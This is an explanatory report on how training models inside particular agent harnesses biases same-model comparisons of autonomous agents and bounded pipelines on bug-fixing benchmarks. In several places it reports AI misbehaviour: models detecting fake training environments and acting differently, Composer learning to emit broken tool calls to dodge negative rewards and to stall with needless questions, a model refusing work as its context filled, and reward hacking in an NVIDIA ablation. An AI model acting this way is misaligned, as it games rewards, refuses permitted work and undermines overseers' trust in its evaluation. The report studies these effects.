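# How agentic post-training biases comparisons of autonomous and bounded AI systems built on the same model

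## What a fixed-model comparison measures and how training can bias it

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test on its own, so developers wrap it in other software, called the harness (or scaffold). The harness supplies the model's instructions and tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns results and errors, manages the growing history, and ends the run. Anyone who tests an "agent" is therefore testing a harness and a model together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

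Harnesses differ greatly in how much freedom they give the model. In an autonomous configuration, the model repeatedly chooses the next action until it decides to stop. In a bounded configuration, fixed code or a person sets the sequence of steps, and the model only fills in each one. Researchers often compare the two by running the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) in both and attributing the difference in score to the configuration. This is a fixed-model comparison. Only the configuration changes, but the model's earlier training can still bias the result. Many current models did part of their training inside agent harnesses, and that training may have raised their scores in one configuration more than in the other.

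### Two ways to fix a bug

Much of the evidence comes from bug fixing, particularly from a benchmark called SWE-bench. Each task pairs a real issue report from the code-sharing site GitHub with the repository it concerns, and the system has to change the code to fix the problem. A fix counts only if it makes the failing automatic tests pass without breaking the others. This report refers to two versions, SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 that people have checked.

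An autonomous agent gets the issue, a set of tools and a working copy of the repository. It might search for the error message, open a file, follow a function into another file, make an edit, run the tests and return to an earlier step if they fail. The model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents at the time could take 30 or 40 turns or more on one issue.

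Their own system, also called Agentless, has no such loop. A fixed program sends the model a series of separate requests. The first requests locate the code to edit. The program gives the model the issue and a tree of file names and has it pick the most suspicious files, then adds files found by a text-similarity search. Next, it gives the model only the headers of the classes and functions in those files and has it pick which ones to examine more closely. It then provides the full code of those and has the model pick the exact places to edit.

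Next, in the repair step, the model writes several candidate patches for those places. Finally, the program has the model write tests that should reproduce the bug and runs them on the original code to pick a good one. It then runs the candidate patches against that test and the repository's existing tests, ranks the patches, and submits the top one. The model never chooses what happens next. This pipeline fixed 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at $0.70 an issue, which beat every open-source agent at the time. Those scores are long out of date, but *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, uses a version of the same design with a simpler location step.

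*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures: one that builds the text the model sees, one that executes the model's output and updates the task state, and one that decides when to stop. The free agent and Agentless both fit this definition. With a free agent, the model's output largely determines the next prompt, because it names the next tool to run. With Agentless, the stage the program has reached determines the kind of prompt that comes next, and the run ends after the last stage regardless of what the model has written.

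Many systems fall between fully autonomous and fully bounded. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes three levels. At the most bounded level, the harness performs every critical step and the model fills slots in a template. At the middle level, the harness does the mechanical work and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault. At the most autonomous level, the model does everything, including submitting the result. A comparison between autonomous and bounded systems therefore needs to state where each system falls in this range.

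### Why the score difference matters for safety

People who worry about what AI systems might do on their own have reasons to like the pipeline. Its steps are known in advance, a reviewer can check the output of each one, and the model has no way to issue a command that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, says that fixed workflows offer predictability and consistency. It warns that agents' errors can compound and that users need some trust in the model's decisions, and it recommends sandboxed testing and guardrails for agents.

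The obvious way to measure how much performance a bounded pipeline gives up is to run the same model as an autonomous agent and compare how many bugs each fixes. The difference appears to be the loss from giving up autonomy. If the agent solves 60% of issues and the pipeline 45%, that loss is 15 percentage points, and a company under competitive pressure may well refuse to accept it for the sake of safety. Overestimating the loss would count against bounded designs that deserved a chance, while people who adopt these designs would be unaware of a real loss if it were underestimated.

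(A pipeline is not automatically the more transparent option. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, a report on a bug-fixing model, list difficulty in monitoring among the drawbacks of the Agentless approach, because mistakes show up only inside long stretches of single-turn reasoning. The price in points buys whatever safety the particular pipeline delivers, and measuring that is a separate job.)

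### Where the weights come from

Developers train a model in stages and save its weights as they go. Each saved set of weights is a checkpoint.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across a huge and varied collection. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) note in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a training recipe from NVIDIA, that pretraining usually uses sequences of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and that the data contain almost no agent interactions. After pretraining, the model can continue text, but it has had little practice at following instructions and almost none at using tools.

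Many developers now add mid-training, a stage of further large-scale training on selected data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with general text. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained their smaller model on 500 billion tokens, in sequences long enough to hold whole repositories. Most of the data were natural programming records, such as proposed code changes and build logs, and a tenth were recorded agent runs from more than ten harnesses. The base checkpoint, meaning the weights before instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, can therefore already reflect some agent training.

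Post-training comes next and takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model worked examples and adjust its weights so that it produces similar output. For an agent, a worked example is a recorded run with all its tool calls. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For bug fixing, the reward can be whether the tests pass. Agentic post-training means either form applied to multi-step tool-use runs in a harness.

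*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent open training recipe from Amazon, fine-tuned a public base model on nine million examples. Agent data supplied about a third of the tokens that counted towards training. Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed, including three for tool use, which covered general agent work, coding and search. The model solved 65.6% of SWE-bench Verified before the coding-agent stage and 67.8% after it. The finished model, two stages later, scored 65.6% again, which may be noise or may be later training undoing earlier gains. In either case, the model's score is hard to interpret without knowing which checkpoint was tested.

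This kind of training can favour one harness because of what the examples contain. Singhal and colleagues keep each harness's own instructions and tool definitions in the recorded runs, and they train the model only on its own turns. The model therefore learns to respond to those particular instructions, tools and error messages. Part of what it learns is programming skill, which should help in any harness, but part is familiarity with one set of tools and one way of working. A developer could instead train for a pipeline. Yang and colleagues observe that a pipeline turns bug fixing into a chain of single-turn problems with checkable answers, which are comparatively easy to train on.

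### The confound, written out

Let Y(c, k) be the expected score of configuration c with checkpoint k, that is, the average over many runs on the tasks in question. The configuration includes everything about the set-up, down to the time limit and the number of candidate patches. Let A be the agent, B the pipeline, and 0 the checkpoint before any training aimed at either. Further training produces a new checkpoint k and moves both scores. Split the movement into a general gain g, which both configurations share, and specific gains, a for the agent and b for the pipeline:

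Y(A, k) = Y(A, 0) + g + a

Y(B, k) = Y(B, 0) + g + b

Subtract the lower line from the upper one and the general gain drops out:

Y(A, k) − Y(B, k) = [Y(A, 0) − Y(B, 0)] + (a − b)

A fixed-model comparison measures the untrained gap plus the difference in specific gains, a − b. Using the same weights in both arms removes the shared gain, g, from the result but leaves a − b.

The split depends on a convention, because subtracting five points from g and adding five to both a and b would leave every score unchanged. When training targets only the agent, the natural choice is to set b to zero. The pipeline's gain then counts as general, and any additional gain by the agent counts as agent-specific.

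Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Checkpoint | Agent (A) | Pipeline (B) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for either | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Trained for A | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| Trained for B | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Each with its own trained checkpoint | 60 | 55 | +5 |

Training for the agent lifts the pipeline from 30 to 45, a general gain of 15. It lifts the agent by 40, so 25 of those points are specific to the agent. Adding 25 to the initial gap of −10 gives the +15 in the table. Training for the pipeline lifts the agent by 20 and the pipeline by 25, so the specific gain is only 5, on the pipeline's side, and the gap becomes −15. Three researchers who each tested a different checkpoint would report that the pipeline wins by 10, that the agent wins by 15, and that the pipeline wins by 15, and each result would be correct for the checkpoint tested.

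The +5 in the last row compares two different checkpoints, so the general gains no longer cancel. It equals the untrained gap of −10, plus the agent's full gain of 40, minus the pipeline's full gain of 25. A fixed-model test of the agent-trained checkpoint would report +15. The 10-point difference is what the pipeline gains from using its own checkpoint (55) rather than the agent's (45). Anyone with only an agent-trained model lacks the pipeline's score on its own checkpoint. Getting that score takes another training run, which is presumably why so few people have it.

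The additive formula is an accounting device, and it becomes less reliable near the ends of the scale. A model that has never learned to call tools may score close to zero as an agent, however much it knows about code. Yang and colleagues mention generic pretrained models that fail to use tools or get stuck repeating themselves. The untrained gap measured on such a model mostly reflects whether it can call tools, so checkpoint 0 should not be treated as a neutral baseline.

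### What real specific gains look like

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested open models in several coding harnesses before and after fine-tuning. All the harnesses were autonomous, so the results show that training can favor the harness it used, but they don't measure how much this would affect a comparison with a bounded pipeline. One starting model was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which Thangarajah and colleagues call untrained although it had already been instruction-tuned. It solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness and 27.6% in OpenCode. After fine-tuning on OpenHands runs, it solved 49.7% in OpenHands and 35.8% in OpenCode, so OpenHands went from 2.4 points behind to 13.9 points ahead. By the convention above, 8.2 points of the OpenHands improvement were general and 16.3 were specific to OpenHands. The OpenHands scores come from earlier published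 reports and the OpenCode scores from Thangarajah and colleagues' own runs, so differences in testing may explain some of the gap, but probably not the whole 16-point swing.

Training can also tilt the comparison away from the training harness. Another model in the same study, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, was also trained on OpenHands runs and gained 23.6 points there over its starting model. It gained more, 29.6 points, in mini-swe-agent, a bare harness of about a hundred lines that played no part in its training. The gap between the two harnesses therefore shrank from 21 points to 15. In OpenCode, the same model fell from 18.4% to 8.4% because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read. By the convention, the "general" gain between OpenHands and OpenCode is minus 10 points.

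Knowing which harness a model was trained in is not enough to determine the size or direction of the bias. How well training transfers to another harness also depends on the original harness. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes poor transfer from the OpenHands harness to the SWE-agent harness, and moderately good transfer in the opposite direction.

Developers also adapt harnesses to models. Anthropic's developers noticed that their model made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the root directory, so they changed the tool to require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. Hundreds of small repairs like that make a harness fit one model's habits. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that after developers optimise a harness for a particular model, later changes to the weights can break the fit. This mutual adjustment, called co-adaptation,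 adds a second source of bias if an agent harness has been tuned around a model for months and the competing pipeline was built for the experiment.

The general problem predates agents. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 base models on two standard exams, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. For the same pretraining compute, newer models beat older ones by about 7 points on the knowledge exam and 19 on the mathematics exam. After every model received the same task-specific fine-tuning, the difference fell to about half a point on each. They also reproduced the effect by fine-tuning some of the older models on the task, which gave those models a similar lead over the rest. Fine-tuning all the older models erased that lead. In this report, the confound affects a comparison between two configurations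 of one model, rather than between different models on one test. It is easier to miss here because identical weights seem to guarantee a fair comparison.

### Crossing the checkpoints with the configurations

A single fixed-model comparison fills in one row of the table above. To complete the table, researchers can use a crossed design, in which they train a checkpoint for each configuration from a common starting point and test every checkpoint in every configuration.

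Wang and colleagues show how to analyze such a grid statistically. They split a model's score in a harness into an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness, an interaction term for how well that model and harness suit each other, and run-to-run variation. They tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three repeats, and found that the harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. A comparison that uses only one model cannot separate the harness effect from the interaction.

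Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* for varying models and harnesses together, for much the same reason. They also cite cases where changing only the harness moves one model's score considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They class this difference as a harness effect, and it may be one. But the company that trained the model also makes Claude Code, so some of the 9.5 points could come from the fit between model and harness, and these two scores are not enough to show how much.

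Comparing finished models across harnesses can show that model and harness interact, but not why. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Finding the Right Fit* that, on one set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in a leaner harness called PI. This 38-point swing is a very large interaction, but the models differ in size, data, developer and other ways, so we can't tell how much of it came from training in a particular harness. The crossed design varies the training itself and keeps the starting weights the same.

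The estimated effect of the harness also depends on which cells an analyst compares. In the invented example, the agent and the pipeline each average 50 across the two trained checkpoints, so an analyst comparing those averages would report no effect. But the averages include the agent running on pipeline-trained weights and the pipeline running on agent-trained weights, pairings that nobody would choose to deploy. Comparing only the two matched cells, where each system runs on the weights trained for it, gives a difference of +5.

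### Three questions, and which number answers each

Whether a − b counts as an error depends on what the person running the test wanted to know.

Suppose a team has access to a released model that it cannot retrain, and must choose which configuration to use. If the model has had agent training, the agent scores 15 points higher in the invented example. Correcting for the specific gain would mislead them, because the team will get that gain when it uses the agent.

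Someone deciding what kind of system to build, fund or require over the next few years needs to know which configuration would work better if developers trained equally for both. Here the agent would win by 5, so the fixed-model figure of 15 is three times too large. Had the released model been trained for the pipeline, the same method would have given −15 and picked the wrong winner. For this question, a − b is an error because it reflects which configuration developers have so far chosen to train for. An observer who takes it for a fact about autonomy will conclude that bounded systems are inherently weak, developers will keep training agents, and the next round of tests will seem to confirm that conclusion. It is hard to decide whether "equally" should refer to data, compute or effort. One way to make it precise is matched adaptation, which gives each configuration the same training budget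 before the test.

An operator who already runs an agent and is thinking of restricting it, perhaps after an incident or because a regulator insists, needs to know what is lost by bounding a model already trained as an agent. On the day of the switch, the loss is 60 minus 45, or 15 points. The buying team gets the same figure because both use the same row, but the team's answer could favor either system depending on which model it bought, while the operator's question assumes an agent-trained checkpoint. Part of the operator's loss is real, because the pipeline leaves some agent-specific skill unused.

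If the developer can train a checkpoint for the pipeline, the 15-point loss shrinks to 5 points, plus the cost of the training. The 15-point figure is a fair estimate of the loss from bounding this model now, but it is a poor guide to how much performance bounded systems have to lose in general.

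## How coding models are trained inside particular harnesses

How strongly a released model favours autonomous configurations depends on its post-training, which developers describe only in part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, have each made definite statements about the tools they trained their models with. Many of the other claims about this training are guesses by outsiders that are often repeated as fact.

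### What the developers have disclosed

Cursor has disclosed the most about this kind of training. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began as Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor gave it further pretraining, mostly on code, and then ran reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks. The tasks ran in the harness that Cursor's customers use, with equivalent tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands and searching the code and the web. Cursor ran a separate copy of its production servers to support this. It deliberately made some training environments check tool arguments more strictly than the product does, and left certain tools out of some environments to make the model easier to steer.

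Federico Cassano of Cursor gave a reason for this care in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment, and that it then behaves differently in training than in production.

It is hard to tell how much of Composer 2's improvement is programming skill and how much is fit with the harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points when Cursor ran both in its own harness, but by less than a point against the score Moonshot reports for Kimi. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the successor model Composer 2.5, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

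In a May 2025 safety document, OpenAI reported that it had trained codex-1, a version of its o3 model for software engineering, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks "in a variety of environments", partly so that it would keep running tests until they passed (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not specify whether "environments" meant different code repositories or different harnesses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) contains the same description and adds that GPT-5-Codex is optimised for agentic coding in Codex, the company's own harness.

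In its developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI states that it trained the model to excel at one file-editing format and that training mainly used a dedicated terminal tool. Other custom tools, such as semantic search or memory, can work, but the model has not necessarily been post-trained on them. OpenAI also recommends small harness details that keep the input close to what was used in training, such as truncating any tool output to 10,000 tokens, half from the beginning and half from the end.

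In these documents, OpenAI does not say whether the training harness was Codex itself, what share of the runs used it, or whether other harnesses were also used. The developers of KAT-Coder-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.6, by contrast, deliberately train across many harnesses. Vaughan, in *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses*, states flatly that the models trained on the official Codex command-line loop. That is a reasonable reading of the guide, but OpenAI does not say it explicitly.

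Anthropic reports training Claude on individual tools. *How tool use works* lists five tools whose schemas Anthropic publishes: memory, a shell, a text editor, desktop control, and browser control. Anthropic describes these schemas as "trained-in", having optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact tool signatures. It says Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than with custom tools that do the same job, but it gives no figures. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* states that each version of the desktop-control tool works only with certain Claude models and that any other pairing returns an error.

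Anthropic does not mention Claude Code in that account, so the claim that it trains Claude inside Claude Code is an inference, though a plausible one. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the team had recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. McAteer takes this as a sign that the weights have absorbed parts of the harness. They may have, but a more capable model might need fewer instructions anyway.

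### How one score reaches every token

A reinforcement learning run starts when the harness builds a prompt from its instructions, its tool definitions and the task. The model writes a response, which usually contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness carries out the call and adds the result, known as an observation, to the history. The model then writes its next response using the updated history. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit, and a scoring program judges the final result, for example by running tests.

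One complete attempt is a rollout. In the notation of the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, a model with weights θ chooses its i-th action with probability

π_θ(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_{i−1}, y_{i−1})

Here x is the prompt, each a is an earlier action and each y is the observation the harness returned for that action. The harness supplies most of the prompt and formats every observation, so what the model learns is tied to that harness's text.

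Cursor samples a group of rollouts for the same task and updates the weights according to how good each one was. In a simple version of this method, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose two of four rollouts pass the tests and score 1, while the other two score 0. The average is 0.5, so the passing rollouts get an advantage of +0.5 and the failing ones −0.5. Training makes every token the model wrote in a passing rollout a little more likely, and every token it wrote in a failing rollout a little less likely. This update excludes the tokens in the harness's observations.

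The +0.5 reinforces the reasoning that found the bug, but also the tokens that named the edit tool and the closing message. Over many rollouts, the pushes roughly cancel for anything that appears equally often in successes and failures, while whatever is more common in successes becomes a habit. If the harness rejects a badly formed call, the model loses a turn and perhaps fails the task, so training discourages that form, but the final score doesn't penalize a bad call that the harness silently repairs.

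This signal gets weaker as rollouts get longer. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions earned a reward, was increasingly difficult because rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One bad call among hundreds of good ones hardly changes the result, so developers add smaller rewards for particular behaviours. While training Composer 2, Cursor's team noticed the model leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or using no tools except the terminal. The team adds extra rewards when such behaviour emerges.

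Such rewards can teach bad habits too. Cursor also trains Composer on live user sessions, where, according to a summary by daily.dev, the model learned to emit broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Neither habit has much to do with programming ability, and both would lower the model's score in any other configuration where they persisted.

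### File edits and the tool-call format

Training in a harness can teach a model at least five habits: using a particular tool-call format, judging when to stop, relying on execution feedback, working with one method of shortening context, and planning over many turns. The evidence is strongest for the tool-call format, and most of it comes from file editing.

Suppose a function that computes an average divides by the wrong number. OpenAI's apply_patch tool takes the correction as a patch:

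```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: stats.py
@@ def average(values):
-    return sum(values) / (len(values) - 1)
+    return sum(values) / len(values)
*** End Patch
```

The line with the @ signs locates the change, the minus marks a line to remove and the plus marks a line to add. The tool in Anthropic's *Text editor tool* makes the same correction by string replacement:

```
path:    stats.py
old_str: return sum(values) / (len(values) - 1)
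new_str: return sum(values) / len(values)
```

To write a patch, the model has to get the markers right. To replace a string, it has to copy the old text exactly, including the spaces, and the harness rejects the edit if that text appears more than once in the file.

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz write that OpenAI's models were trained to edit files with patches and Anthropic's with string replacement. They say either model can use either tool, but it uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar format, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. They publish no numbers for these effects, but Cursor tracks tool errors for each tool and model, so the claim is probably based on data.

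Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, measured a related failure in Pi, an open-source harness. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase", and Pi rejected the calls. The replacement text was correct to the byte in the calls that Ronacher inspected. Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time in one user's session, and removing its earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate. The failures disappeared in strict mode, which appears to stop the model from writing fields outside the schema. Older Claude models did not have the problem, and neither did the Codex models that Ronacher tried.

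Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code's edit tool takes one old string, one new string and an optional flag, and its software drops unknown fields without raising an error. A model trained there would earn full reward for a call with a stray field, and might also learn that an edit can have one extra field at the end. His explanation fits the evidence well, but Claude Code is closed source and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

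The failure occurred only when the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem earlier in the conversation, never on a fresh, single-turn request to edit a file. A pipeline that begins every step with a fresh prompt might therefore avoid the failure entirely, while a custom agent harness would perform worse because of it. In that case, the agent training would bias the comparison towards the pipeline.

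The largest public numbers come from *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, February 2026). Bölük created 180 tasks by taking random files from the code of React, a JavaScript project, and adding small mechanical bugs, such as a swapped operator, a flipped true/false value or a deleted early return. For each task, the model started a fresh session with a plain-English description of the bug and tools to read, edit and write files. Bölük then compared the result with the original file. He tested sixteen models (one more than in the title), with three runs per task.

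Bölük varied only the edit tool. One version used OpenAI-style patches, another used string replacement, and the third used hashline, Bölük's own invention, which attaches a short code to every line the model reads. The model edits lines by citing their codes instead of copying out the old text. If the file has changed since the model read it, the codes no longer match and the harness rejects the edit.

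Patches were the worst format for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat string replacement for most. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. The weakest models gained most from a change of format. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3%. Grok 4 Fast used 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer wasted them on retries.

The test shows that format matters, but not how much of the effect comes from training, since patches may simply be harder to write. Hashline was new, so no model could have trained on it, yet most did at least as well with it as with string replacement, which many harnesses use. So an unfamiliar format need not hurt performance if it is easy enough to use. Bölük also guesses that OpenAI's servers bias the Codex models' choice of tokens towards valid patches. OpenAI's explanation is that it trained the model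 on the format.

Grok Code Fast 1's 6.7% reflects a format failure that looks like a lack of ability. This kind of benchmark scores the final file, so when the harness rejects an edit, the file stays unchanged and the task counts as failed, just as if the model had misunderstood the bug. Anyone who saw only the patch score would conclude that the model could hardly program, when it could fix about two thirds of these bugs. To tell format failures from a lack of ability, testers have to count rejected calls separately from wrong edits.

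A rough formula helps with the comparison between agents and pipelines. For a single attempt, and treating the two chances as independent,

P(solved) = P(right change) × P(edit accepted)

Suppose a model finds the right change 70% of the time, but the harness accepts only half of its edits. With one attempt at writing the edit, it solves 35% of tasks. An agent that sees the error message and can try three times has an 87.5% chance of getting an edit accepted, so it solves about 61%. OpenAI recommends returning a helpful message when a patch fails so that the model can correct it. If the agent were compared with a pipeline that has no retries, the 26-point gap would look like an effect of bounding the model, even though it comes from errors in writing the edit. A pipeline can close some of that gap by sampling several candidate patches, as Agentless does.

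So a bounded configuration can benefit from the model's habit of using a particular edit format if its designer picks the right format, and performs worse otherwise. This loss has been measured only in agents and is inferred for pipelines. The designer can easily avoid it by requesting edits in the model's native format or having fixed code convert the model's answer. After reading Ronacher, Willison (2026) asked whether independent harnesses now need a separate edit tool for each family of models, and a pipeline may need the same for a fair comparison.

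Even in their native harness, models do not always use the edit format they were trained on. In a note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex repository, a developer estimates that 22% of file edits bypassed apply_patch before a change to the prompt. According to ZenML, Cursor found that Codex models sometimes fell back on short Python scripts for difficult edits, and it renamed its tools to resemble shell commands. A model in a pipeline without a shell cannot fall back on such scripts.

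### Habits that depend on having many turns

The other four habits concern how a whole run proceeds. They are less useful in a pipeline, because its program determines most of that.

The simplest mismatch between a model and a harness is over when a run should end. Many agent harnesses end the run at any response without a tool call. Older GPT models often announced an action in one turn and carried it out in the next, so such a harness would stop them before they acted. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, tested three rules for ending a run on three models and 13 tasks, and all 117 runs finished normally. One of the rules included a check for announcements with no action behind them, which caught GPT-4o twice. The mismatch is therefore real but was rare in this test. Arize had seen much more of it in earlier versions of GPT, and all of these models are now old.

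Developers can also train the opposite habit, persistence. In April 2025 it still had to come from the prompt. OpenAI reported in *Using GPT-4.1* that three reminders for agents, including one to keep going until the problem was solved, raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. In the later Codex guide, OpenAI reverses its advice on planning and tells developers to remove any request for an upfront plan or status updates, because such requests can make the model stop before the work is complete.

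Cursor also trained Composer 2 to judge how much effort a task deserves. It subtracted a penalty from the reward,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

where x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5 (values chosen here for easy arithmetic), the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the next 7 another 2. Extra effort is expensive on a short task and cheap on a long one. Cursor found that the model learned efficient behaviour from this, such as making several tool calls at once.

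A pipeline makes little use of most of this training because its program decides when each step ends. The training may also make the model perform worse in a pipeline. If a step asks only for a plan, a model with a strong habit of continuing until it has working code could go on to write the code. If a step needs one long, careful answer, a model that was penalized for length during training could answer too briefly. Both harms are inferences, since none of the developers has published a measurement of either.

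OpenAI explicitly aimed to train codex-1 to use execution feedback, running tests repeatedly until they passed. A bounded system can use this habit if its fixed code runs the tests and returns the output to the model for another attempt. Agentless runs tests only to select among finished patches, so the model cannot revise a patch after a failure. Training in a loop could hurt performance there if it has weakened the model's first drafts. This is conceivable because a reward for the final result gives little weight to the quality of the first attempt, but it remains an inference.

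Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to settle on one confident answer and narrows the range of its attempts. A pipeline like Agentless, which samples many patches and keeps the best, would then have less variety to choose from. Cursor's team found no such trade-off for Composer 2, whose average score and best score among several attempts both rose during training. Those attempts were agent rollouts, however, and single-turn patches might behave differently.

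Long runs also fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Harnesses deal with this through compaction, which replaces older history with something shorter. McAteer quotes OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which described the model as "natively trained" to work across several context windows using compaction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) attributes GPT-5.2-Codex's further improvement on long tasks to compaction.

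According to Cursor, Composer 2 writes its own summary when a run gets long and continues from there. The final reward covers the summaries as well as the actions, so training reinforces summaries that led to a solution and discourages those that lost vital information. In Cursor's experiments, this method consistently produced fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt and used far fewer tokens. Cursor has therefore measured a benefit to the agent, though in its own harness.

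A pipeline that gives each step a short, fresh prompt never needs the skill. It probably loses nothing else, unless its program shortens long files or logs in a way that is unfamiliar to the model. OpenAI's advice on cutting tool output suggests that this can hurt performance but doesn't say by how much. The pipeline may even do better, because its short prompts never fill the context window. Heule and Katz observed one model begin to refuse work as its window filled up, giving the size of the task as the reason. They do not trace the behaviour to training.

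Coding harnesses often include a separate tool for planning over many turns. OpenAI's harness has one called update_plan, and *Claude Code Tools*, a list of the 18 tools in Claude Code in December 2025, includes TodoWrite. Cursor penalized Composer 2 in training for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, so at least one developer has directly trained how a model uses its to-do list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have not published separate measurements of how much planning this way improves results.

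In a pipeline, the programmer has already made the plan, so the model's skill at revising plans goes unused. Agent training may also do harm if the model tries to do the whole job at once, for example by proposing a fix when it was asked only for a list of suspicious files. Leaving agent instructions out of the prompt may not prevent this, because the habit is trained into the weights. Less rigid designs could use the habit by having the model write a plan once and a person approve it, after which fixed code takes the model through the steps. Such a system would keep some of the benefit of agent training and still let a reviewer see the whole course of the run in advance.

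## One Qwen checkpoint tested and trained in four coding harnesses

Developers have disclosed that they train models in particular harnesses, but not how many points this adds to the models' scores. In May 2026, researchers at NVIDIA published an experiment that comes closer to measuring that effect. They tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B from Alibaba's Qwen team, on SWE-bench Verified in four coding harnesses. They then trained a separate copy of the model in each harness and tested each copy in the harness it was trained in.

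The harnesses were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Qwen Code and Pi. Qwen Code is the model's native harness, and Qwen describes it as "optimized for Qwen models". Pi is the open-source harness in which Ronacher found the stray edit fields. It has a very short system prompt and only four tools, which read files, write files, edit files and run shell commands.

### Recording tokens from an unmodified harness

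Reinforcement learning in an existing harness is awkward because the harness runs the agent loop, while the training software needs an exact record of what the model did. Developers have often rebuilt the agent inside the training software, which risks training the model in a slightly different setup from the one people use. NVIDIA's framework, Polar, leaves the harness unchanged and works at the point where the harness calls the model.

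For each attempt at a task, Polar starts a container that holds the repository and the ordinary harness. The harness sends its requests to a proxy, which forwards them to the server running the model, returns the replies and records both. When the harness finishes, Polar tests the patch in a fresh container and uses the result as the reward for the whole attempt. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes much the same arrangement for training a model in Pi.

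The proxy has to record tokens because the same text can often split into tokens in more than one way, so training on a transcript might reinforce tokens that the model never chose. Polar stores the probability that the model gave each token, which the training method later compares with the probability under the updated weights. Polar also marks the text that the harness inserted so that the update can exclude it.

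Each request usually repeats the history so far, so an attempt with 50 model calls leaves 50 overlapping records. Polar merges the calls that continue one conversation and starts a new record where the harness has rewritten the history or launched a sub-agent. Over three training steps, merging cut the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 190 minutes to 35. The researchers also tried leaving the calls separate and giving each one the reward for the whole attempt. This led to significant reward hacking, meaning the model found ways to earn reward without properly doing the task.

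### The training runs

The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, much as Cursor's method does. Le, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) that the standard version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the attempt's advantage, so a success counts for more when successes are rare. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, so GRPO can't train the model in a harness where it never succeeds.

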